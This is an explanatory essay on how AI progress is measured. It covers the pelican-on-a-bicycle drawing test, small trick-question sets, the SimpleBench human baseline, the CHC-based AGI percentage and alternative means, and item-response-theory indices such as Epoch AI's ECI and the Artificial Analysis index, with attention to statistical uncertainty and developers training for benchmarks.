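Willison at first relied on nobody bothering to cheat on his test. As the test became famous, he relied more on being able to catch cheating. If a model drew superb pelicans on bicycles, he would ask it to draw other animals on other vehicles, and a sudden drop in quality would reveal that it had been trained for the test.

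In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, and ran each prompt three times on each of seven models from different developers, for 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each drawing from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

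Bicycles may be harder to draw than skateboards, so Castillo also fitted a regression that allowed for the difficulty of each combination. Castillo used it to test whether any developer's model did better on pelicans, bicycles or the two together than its other drawings would predict. Only one of the 21 estimates was statistically significant, a 0.27-point advantage for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests.

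This is decent evidence against crude cheating by a single developer, but the estimates have margins of about ±0.6 points, so the method could miss a smaller boost. It also compares each developer with the average of the seven, so if all of them had trained on pelicans to the same extent, the regression would have attributed the improvement to pelicans being easier to draw. Castillo also didn't check the judge's ratings for consistency.

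He also points out that the experiment can't detect whether a developer trains its models on SVG drawing in general, since drawings of every animal and vehicle would improve together. Google seems to do this. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, shared an animation of a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had denied that his company optimised for SVG art, though a pelican on a bicycle later appeared in the company's launch video for GPT-6 Astra.

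General training of this kind isn't cheating, because the models do draw better. But it weakens any link between drawing and other abilities, as Goodhart's law predicts. Willison praised the study in a July 2026 response to Castillo and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

By November 2026 the pelican was so easy that Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* used it as a control that every model passes. Willison still asks models to draw pelicans, but he has added a harder prompt for an animation of the city of Yonkers standing up as a giant robot and stomping around New York. The new task separates the leading models again, but using it means starting a new series.

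### What does four out of five mean?

Judging is less a matter of taste when questions have right or wrong answers. Alan Thompson writes sets of trick questions called ALPrompts, which he marks out of five and replaces as models improve. His log, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, records that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 5/5 on the version for the first half of 2024. No model scored above 2/5 on the next version until September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 got full marks on every ALPrompt. Thompson had expected that to take much longer.

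Five marks are very few. Suppose each comes from a separate question, and a model has a fixed probability *p* of getting any question of that kind right. The chance of exactly four right answers is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), because any of the five could be the miss, and the chance of five is *p*⁵. Those two formulas give the following:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 4 or more | Chance of scoring 4 or less |
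|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 19% | 97% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 23% |
| 99.5% | Nearly 100% | 2.5% |

If a model answers 4 out of 5 questions correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to 99.5%, so the model might fail most questions of this type or almost none. The interval leaves out any true rate that would produce a score at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. With 160 right out of 200, also 80%, the interval would be roughly 74% to 85%.

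In February 2025 Thompson gave xAI's Grok-3 a score of 2/5 on the version that o1 had solved, and 4/5 when it used extended reasoning. The same ability could easily produce both scores, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would get two or fewer right about 32% of the time and four or more right about 34% of the time. The jump to o1 is more convincing, because a model with a true rate of 40% would get all five right only about 1% of the time, and o1 did it on more than one version.

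Grok-3 also scored 5/5 on the oldest version of the test and 1/5 on the newest, so scores from different versions don't belong on the same trend line.

### Nine people and 25 questions each

SimpleBench is a larger collection of trick questions, with more than 200 multiple-choice items on everyday space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Its makers wanted questions that non-specialists would answer better than leading models. According to SimpleBench's own page, nine people averaged 83.7%, while GPT-4o scored 17.8% and o1-preview 41.7%.

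Models took about two years to close the gap with the human average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025. In June 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 passed the human average with 86.6%, and GPT-6 Astra practically matched the human average with 83.6%. Thompson took Fable 5.1's result to mean that the average person no longer reliably beat the best models on any public text-only benchmark.

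The models' rise is far too large to be luck. The human baseline is much less certain because each of the nine people answered only 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's guide to the benchmark, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or nearly 5 percentage points either way, which is larger than Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points.

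The answers aren't fully independent, since some people are better at trick questions than others. If the nine individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin on their average would be about 8 points, and the true human average could be anywhere from 76% to 91%. On that assumption, AI might have overtaken the average person with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or might not have done so even with Fable 5.1. Testing a few hundred more people on the same questions would narrow the range considerably.

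## How is a percentage of AGI calculated from a list of human abilities?

A tracker can borrow its list of abilities from psychologists, who have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides that adult's abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, so a model's total out of 100 is its percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

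The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Its developers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering digits are usually also good at remembering words, both tests probably draw on a shared ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the theory's three levels as a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who shaped it, co-wrote the AGI definition with 32 others.

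### Ten domains, ten points each

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
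| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

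Hendrycks and colleagues split each domain's ten points among narrower abilities, with each point worth 1% of the total. In on-the-spot reasoning, four points go to induction, two each to deduction and to understanding other people's beliefs, and one each to planning and to adapting to a hidden rule. Planning therefore counts as much as recognising letters. GPT-5 missed two of the induction points and the adaptation point.

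The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on the originals. The definition is harder to saturate than an ordinary benchmark because graders can replace an outdated test without changing the task. But grading requires judgement, so two careful graders could arrive at different totals. The published figure for GPT-5 has also changed, from 58% in an earlier version of the paper to 57%.

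Ten of the 30 points separating GPT-4 from GPT-5 came from seeing and hearing, which the graded version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all. Reasoning added seven, mathematics six, reading and writing four, working memory two, and general knowledge one. In 2025, GPT-5 had 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other abilities.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Laura Hiscott attribute most of the lost reasoning points to weak visual perception. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in text. GPT-5 also earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, having made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test. Anthropic's models did so far less often, so a grader who had chosen one of them in 2025 would probably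 have given a different score for that ability. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but they think long-term memory needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

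Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for those newer models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, when run in software that lets it work as an agent, but gave no score. So the 57% score describes a model from August 2025 and doesn't measure the state of AI at the end of 2026.

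### Can mathematics make up for a missing memory?

Adding up the points gives the same result as taking the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, each expressed as a percentage of that domain's maximum. GPT-5's percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which sum to 570 and have a mean of 57.

In an arithmetic mean, a point in one ability counts as much as a point in any other. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory give it the same total as scoring 50% on both would. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can be misleading, since a model with 90% overall but no long-term memory would be useless for much of what people do. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

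Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula instead. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with a dial, p, that controls how far one ability can make up for another:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the generalized mean is the arithmetic mean. At p = 0.5, it is calculated by taking the square root of each score, averaging the roots and squaring the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores average about 7.0, which gives 49%. Taking roots shrinks large scores more than small ones, so strengths raise the result less than they do in the arithmetic mean.

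As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If a model's score in one domain halves, its score in another must double to keep the overall result the same. At p = −1, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. With ten domains, the harmonic mean can never be more than ten times the lowest score, so a model that scores 3% on memory can't exceed 30% overall, however well it does in the other nine.

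A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined, since it would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive value, and the published results match a value of one millionth of full marks. Fourati then averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1 to get a single figure.

The table below applies these formulas to GPT-5's current scores and to the same scores with long-term memory storage raised to 1% and to 30%. The 30% case is a thought experiment from Fourati's paper.

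| Formula | Memory at 0% (with floor) | Memory at 1% | Memory at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, p = 1 | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Geometric mean, p = 0 | 15% | 39% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean, p = −1 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Fourati's average over p | 23% | 36% | 54% |

(Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are 58%, 50%, 16%, 0% and 24%, because they start from the earlier total of 58%.)

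Raising memory from 0% to 30% adds three points to the arithmetic mean and 31 to Fourati's average. That fits the intuition that fixing the worst weakness matters most. But the first 1% of memory adds 13 points and the next 29% adds only 18, which is hard to believe as a measure of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage, and they grade in coarse steps. Under Fourati's formula, a grader who recorded 1% instead of 0% would raise GPT-5's overall score by about half.

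The geometric mean is worse because its result depends largely on the floor. GPT-5 scores 15% with a floor of a millionth, 8% with a billionth and 0% with a true zero. Fourati's average is much steadier, at 22% with a true zero and 23% with the floor, but it depends on an arbitrary range of p. A model with a zero on any ability scores almost nothing for every negative p, and half the range is negative. If Fourati had averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would have scored about 45%. The amnesiac model with full marks on everything else would score about 38% over the full range, compared with 90% from simple addition.

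Fourati's external evidence for the stricter number, which puts GPT-5 at 24% rather than 58%, is weak. The lower number is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but percentages on different tests don't share a unit. By June 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 85%, and it would be odd to conclude that the best model was 85% of the way to AGI.

The score also depends on where the grader applies the formula. When Fourati used geometric averaging inside the domains as well, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, mostly because of the single point it missed for adaptation. The partial mark for induction lowered the score a little more. Anyone who thinks strengths shouldn't offset weaknesses has to decide how narrow a weakness can be and still count.

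Every formula gives 100% to a model that scores 100% in every domain, but the formulas differ in what they count as halfway. The arithmetic mean probably measures fairly well how much of the list is done, and the stricter means come closer to measuring how much of a person's work the model could take on, though nobody has checked either against real work.

### What happens when the weights change

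The OECD handbook on composite indicators, written with help from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends varying an index's weights and formulas and reporting how much the result changes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one option among many, but they don't report such a test, although it would be easy to run one from their table.

If each domain's weight can range from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights add up to 100%, GPT-5's score can range from 43.5% to 70.5%. The lowest score comes from putting the heaviest weights on its five worst domains, and the highest from putting them on its five best. Reasonable people could therefore defend any score in this 27-point range, which is nearly as wide as the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

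The boundaries between domains also affect the weights. McGrew's older list, which *A minimal dynamical model* reproduces, counts long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, so long-term memory gets 20% of the total. Either grouping is defensible, but with the two merged, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on the combined domain and 61% overall.

GPT-5's ranking above GPT-4 is far more secure than either model's percentage, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains. No choice of weights, and no mean in Fourati's family, could put GPT-4 ahead. When two models have different strengths, their ranking can depend on the weights or the mean. Fourati also lists scores on 17 benchmarks for several models from late 2025. On a simple average, GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2% to 56.5%. On a geometric mean, Claude leads by 42.3% to 39.7%,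 mostly because GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%.

### Google DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues would give a model and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then work out what share of the people the model beats on each of ten faculties. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. They don't combine these into a total, so they don't need a formula. They want private test questions, so that models can't have seen the answers, and outside auditors for both the tasks and the results.

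Their list overlaps only partly with the CHC one. It includes metacognition, meaning a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Speed has a tenth of the points in the Hendrycks definition, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They would measure it separately on every task.

A profile can still lead to a verdict, but beating the human median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard that only an unusually well-rounded person would meet. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would meet it (½ to the tenth power is 1/1,024). People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but it must be well below half.

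The main drawback is that the paper's profiles describe invented systems, whereas the Hendrycks score, though cruder, has been calculated for real ones. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and in March 2026 Google launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

The two groups also differ on what to grade. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, regardless of how it gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", such as keeping weeks of notes in a model's working text because it can't store memories, or searching the web because it can't reliably recall facts. People use notebooks in a similar way, so it is hard to decide which aids count as workarounds.

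The software around a current model may greatly affect its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that carried its reasoning over from one request to the next. Anyone grading Astra on the ten domains will have to decide which of these systems to grade.

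### Which human is the standard?

Hendrycks and colleagues set 100% at the level of a "well-educated adult", by which they mean someone highly proficient in every area they test. Many graduates couldn't solve the sample calculus problem and would lose points for it. Nobody knows how many, because the paper gives no scores for people on the whole list. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts for lacking solid human comparisons, and they seem right on this point.

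Todd wants a higher bar than beating randomly chosen people, which he doesn't find very interesting because employers hire specialists. He points to an earlier DeepMind scheme that compares AI with skilled adults. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are measuring human-level thinking, not economic value, and they define a separate category, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. Their reply is fair as long as nobody reads 57% as the share of jobs an AI can do.

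A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that "human level" depends on the tools and time allowed, since a mathematician is far better with a pencil than without one, and better still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the models. This makes the comparison fair, but the human level then changes whenever the tools improve.

### Does a theory of human minds fit machines?

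Factor analysis groups abilities by how they vary together among people, but they need not vary the same way among language models. GPT-5, for example, combines a perfect mathematics score with no lasting memory, which would be very strange in a person. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They also point out that AI systems have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly.

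Chojecki (2025) concludes in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* that AGI should be defined by results. His rival index uses a weighted geometric mean to combine ten axes, including autonomy, tool use and economic output.

The best defence of the CHC list is that it can serve as a checklist of things people can do, which is all that a comparison with people requires. It doesn't have to describe how machines work. Aguilera Briones adds that the list has a practical advantage, because psychologists fixed its structure before anyone was arguing about AGI and nobody can quietly drop a domain when a favoured model does badly. In the same audit, Aguilera Briones notes that the tests and weights lack this independence, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose them specifically for AI. Their selection of domains isn't independent either, as their treatment of the body shows.

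### Leaving out the body

McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, awareness of movement and physical coordination. According to *A minimal dynamical model*, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They say they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

The reason is coherent, but CHC theory doesn't support the omission, since it includes the omitted abilities. Other researchers who start from the same theory choose differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps a sensory and motor domain in its generality score. Chojecki includes an axis for embodiment, and Burnell and colleagues list motor control among the things a system might generate, though they leave touch and smell for later.

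If a grader restored the six abilities with equal weights and gave GPT-5 zero on each because it has no body, its score would be 570 divided by 16, or about 36%. Readers have good reason to prefer that figure if they care about plumbing and to ignore it if they care about office work.

### Five trackers in late 2025

| Tracker | Reading | What the end point means |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's countdown | 95% in October 2025 | A median human, with a body |
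| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57% for GPT-5 | A highly proficient adult in ten mental domains |
| Fourati | 24% for GPT-5 | The same adult, with a penalty for uneven abilities |
| Epoch AI's index | 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | No reading | None; a profile of ten percentiles |

The Epoch AI figure isn't a percentage, and no point on its scale marks AGI. The highest of the other three figures comes from *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, the only tracker that requires AI to have a body. That requirement should lower the score, just as adding physical abilities back lowers the Hendrycks total. The countdown does use an easier human standard, but Thompson also awards its points at his own discretion. The 57% and 24% figures differ because they use different formulas. Apart from a one-point revision to GPT-5's total, both are based on the same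 test results for that model.

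## How does a statistical index put many benchmarks on one scale?

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), researchers at Epoch AI estimate how hard each benchmark is from models' results on it. A model gets a high score by doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. The researchers don't set weights by hand, whereas a checklist score depends on how many points someone assigns to each ability. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

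### From a percentage to a position

Epoch AI's *Methodology* builds the index on one formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It makes the expected score follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, flat near 0% for models that are far too weak, steep in the middle, and flat again near 100%. α is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch AI calls its slope. It sets how steep the middle of the curve is, and therefore how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability.

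Rearranging the formula converts a score, s, into a position relative to the benchmark's difficulty: α(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s)). Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with α = 1. For the first, ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so the model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty. For the second, ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the model is one unit below. The models are therefore three units apart, however hard the benchmark is. If α were 2, the same scores would put them one and a half units apart.

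A percentage point counts for much more near the ends of the curve. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7, and a couple of badly marked questions could cause either change. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming each benchmark has its own level of noise. Under its assumptions, a score of 99% leaves a model's capability about five times as uncertain as a score of 50% on the same benchmark. Each model's position therefore depends mostly on the benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

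### Linking models that never took the same test

The formula can also compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 88% | 5 |

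Model Y's 88% on the easy benchmark puts it at 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. Model Z is two units above that difficulty, at 5. So X and Z are six units apart, although they never took the same test and neither benchmark alone could have measured that distance. The formula also predicts that X would score about 2% on the hard benchmark and Z more than 99% on the easy one.

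This calculation assumes the slopes are known. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and Z would be at 3.5, only 4.5 units from X. Model Y's results fit either slope equally well, so the keeper needs a second model that took both benchmarks to tell which is right. Suppose that model scored 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts it at 1. It should then score 12% on the hard benchmark if the slope is 1, but 5% if the slope is 2. A seven-point gap could easily be noise, so the index needs many overlapping results.

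Epoch AI's software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force newer models to score higher.

### Two models pin the scale

Only differences between C and D affect the predictions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points, much as Celsius fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model by this rule:

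ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

If Y and Z in the example were those two models, the three units between them would become 20 points, and X would score 110. The slopes would shrink to match, from 1 per unit to 0.15 per point.

Two real benchmarks have slopes on either side of that. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. If a model improved from 140 to 150, its expected score would rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would report a much bigger advance than someone who followed only WeirdML.

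The index's zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Ten points also may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions set the intervals, as they do for IQ.

### What goes into the index

Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes an earlier version with 41 benchmarks. *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests.

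Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts the scores. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero. It also raises scores on benchmarks with known errors, since a model can't be expected to match a wrong answer key. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main tiers, so a perfect model would have scored only 57%. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes 40/57, or about 70%. If a model also has a score on the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only that score.

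For models tested at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest score on each benchmark. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it slightly favors models tested in more ways, just as publishing the best of several pelican drawings favors models given more tries. It also means that the index doesn't reflect cost.

Developers can choose which results to publish. To counter this, Epoch AI uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones.

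Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because too few people tested them on the same benchmarks. It also requires every model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would have no ECI until somebody tested it on harder benchmarks. A specialised model can have a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

Each published score comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability if the assumptions behind the formula are right. In Epoch AI's data on leading models, o1-mini scored 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and o1 scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The intervals don't overlap, so o1 was almost certainly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval (142.6 to 147.3) overlaps o3's (145.3 to 148.5), so their order is less certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet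 and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores by definition.

The intervals don't cover everything that could move a score. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. People also still choose the benchmarks, which include no physical tasks.

### What *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers were co-authors, but the ECI belongs to Epoch AI. The paper's main dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing.

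Even so, one number per model predicted the known scores fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimates also tracked METR's time horizons, which weren't in the data, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. The current ECI includes METR's results among its 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence.

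The logistic curve is not essential. Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted hidden data about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the curve. Two other standard criteria slightly favoured the curve. But the two shapes imply different distances near the top of a benchmark, so the data are a better guide to which model is ahead than to how far ahead it is. On the curve, going from 88% to 98% is nearly two-thirds as far as going from 27% to 88%, while on the straight line it is about a sixth as far.

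That uncertainty matters for the paper's most surprising comparison. Many people thought GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Ho and colleagues added older data, they got scores of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, on a scale where WinoGrande, an old language test, has a difficulty of zero. The gap was 0.61 between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 0.99 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues describe the later jump as possibly twice as large, but by their figures it is about 1.6 times as large.

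They suggest that users underrated GPT-5 because they had already seen improved models since GPT-4, such as GPT-4o and o3. They also acknowledge that their estimates for early models are especially unreliable. The dataset has only about 100 results from before 2023, so the claim that the later gap was larger is plausible but uncertain.

The overall pace is less sensitive to any single benchmark. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in the main dataset. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, dropping random benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. After adding data on training, they estimated that the computing power needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year, but the plausible range ran from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

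Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers were training models for the benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ten that they don't, all from 2024 or later. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is equivalent to less than three months' progress, and random groupings of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The comparison would not detect training that raised scores on both groups.

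Other weaknesses come from using each benchmark's overall score instead of the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, although the questions would be the same. The hardest benchmarks also probably look harder than they are, because almost every model that has taken them scores near zero, where the curve is flat.

Ho and colleagues propose using the scale to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so they recommend treating a detection only as a reason to investigate further.

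### An average whose contents change

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best-known alternative, and its arithmetic is simpler. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the index. In coding, for example, a test of proposed changes to real open-source software counts for 15%, and a set of command-line tasks counts for 10%.

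One evaluation, which simulates weeks of office work, produces a chess-style Elo rating instead of a percentage. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. The evaluation has a weight of 15%, so this adds 3.75 points to the model's total.

A reader can trace every point of such an index. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under the same conditions, so it doesn't have to combine results from laboratories with different set-ups. The drawback is that scores can drop when the company replaces a saturated test with a harder one. The top score fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026, when version 4.0 swapped three older tests for new ones, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

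Later versions changed the scores of individual models:

| Version, 2026 | Main change | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.1 | | 64.9 | Not yet released |
| 4.1 (June) | Three harder or revised tests, one removal | 60 | 61 |
| 4.1.1 (August) | Better automatic grading | No figure | 63 |
| 4.3 (September) | Removal of a saturated science test, several harder tests | 50 | 51 |

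The first figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and the second from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced version 4.1 a few days later. Neither model got worse over the summer. Better grading alone moved Opus 5's score by two points in August, when Artificial Analysis reported small increases across models.

A new version of the index changes the gaps between models as well as lowering their scores, so readers can't correct for it by adding the same amount to every score. GPT-5.6 Sol was two points behind Opus 5 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and four points behind on version 4.3, by Artificial Analysis' figures.

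The change was larger for models with downloadable weights. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the best of them trailed the overall leader by three points on version 4.3. On version 5, released in October, the gap was 26 points for the best models whose weights were already available, or twelve points counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its weights. ITHome attributes the wider gap to private questions, which now count for 60% of the score and removed gains from training on public tests. That may be right, but version 5 also counts long practical tasks more heavily, and those models may be weaker at them. The total scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

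These revisions are reasonable for someone choosing a model today, who needs tests that separate the current leaders, but they make the index a poor record of progress. The blogger datamager (2026) noticed that the index's top score dropped from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. An index like the ECI avoids this because low scores on a new test raise the test's estimated difficulty instead of lowering the models' estimated capabilities.

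datamager rebuilt the record from archived leaderboards with a method similar to Epoch AI's, but froze each model's score once it was calculated. Adding benchmarks therefore doesn't change old scores, whereas Epoch AI's refitting can change all of them. However, freezing also preserves any early mistakes that later results would have corrected.

Artificial Analysis has since adopted the same general approach. Alongside version 5 of its original index, it launched a Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. The Progress Index covers models since November 2022, and ITHome notes that its design draws on the ECI. The company still uses the original index to measure the current frontier. Globaia, which now charts the ECI, used the original index until version 5 rescored only the newest models, leaving no comparable scores for older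 ones.

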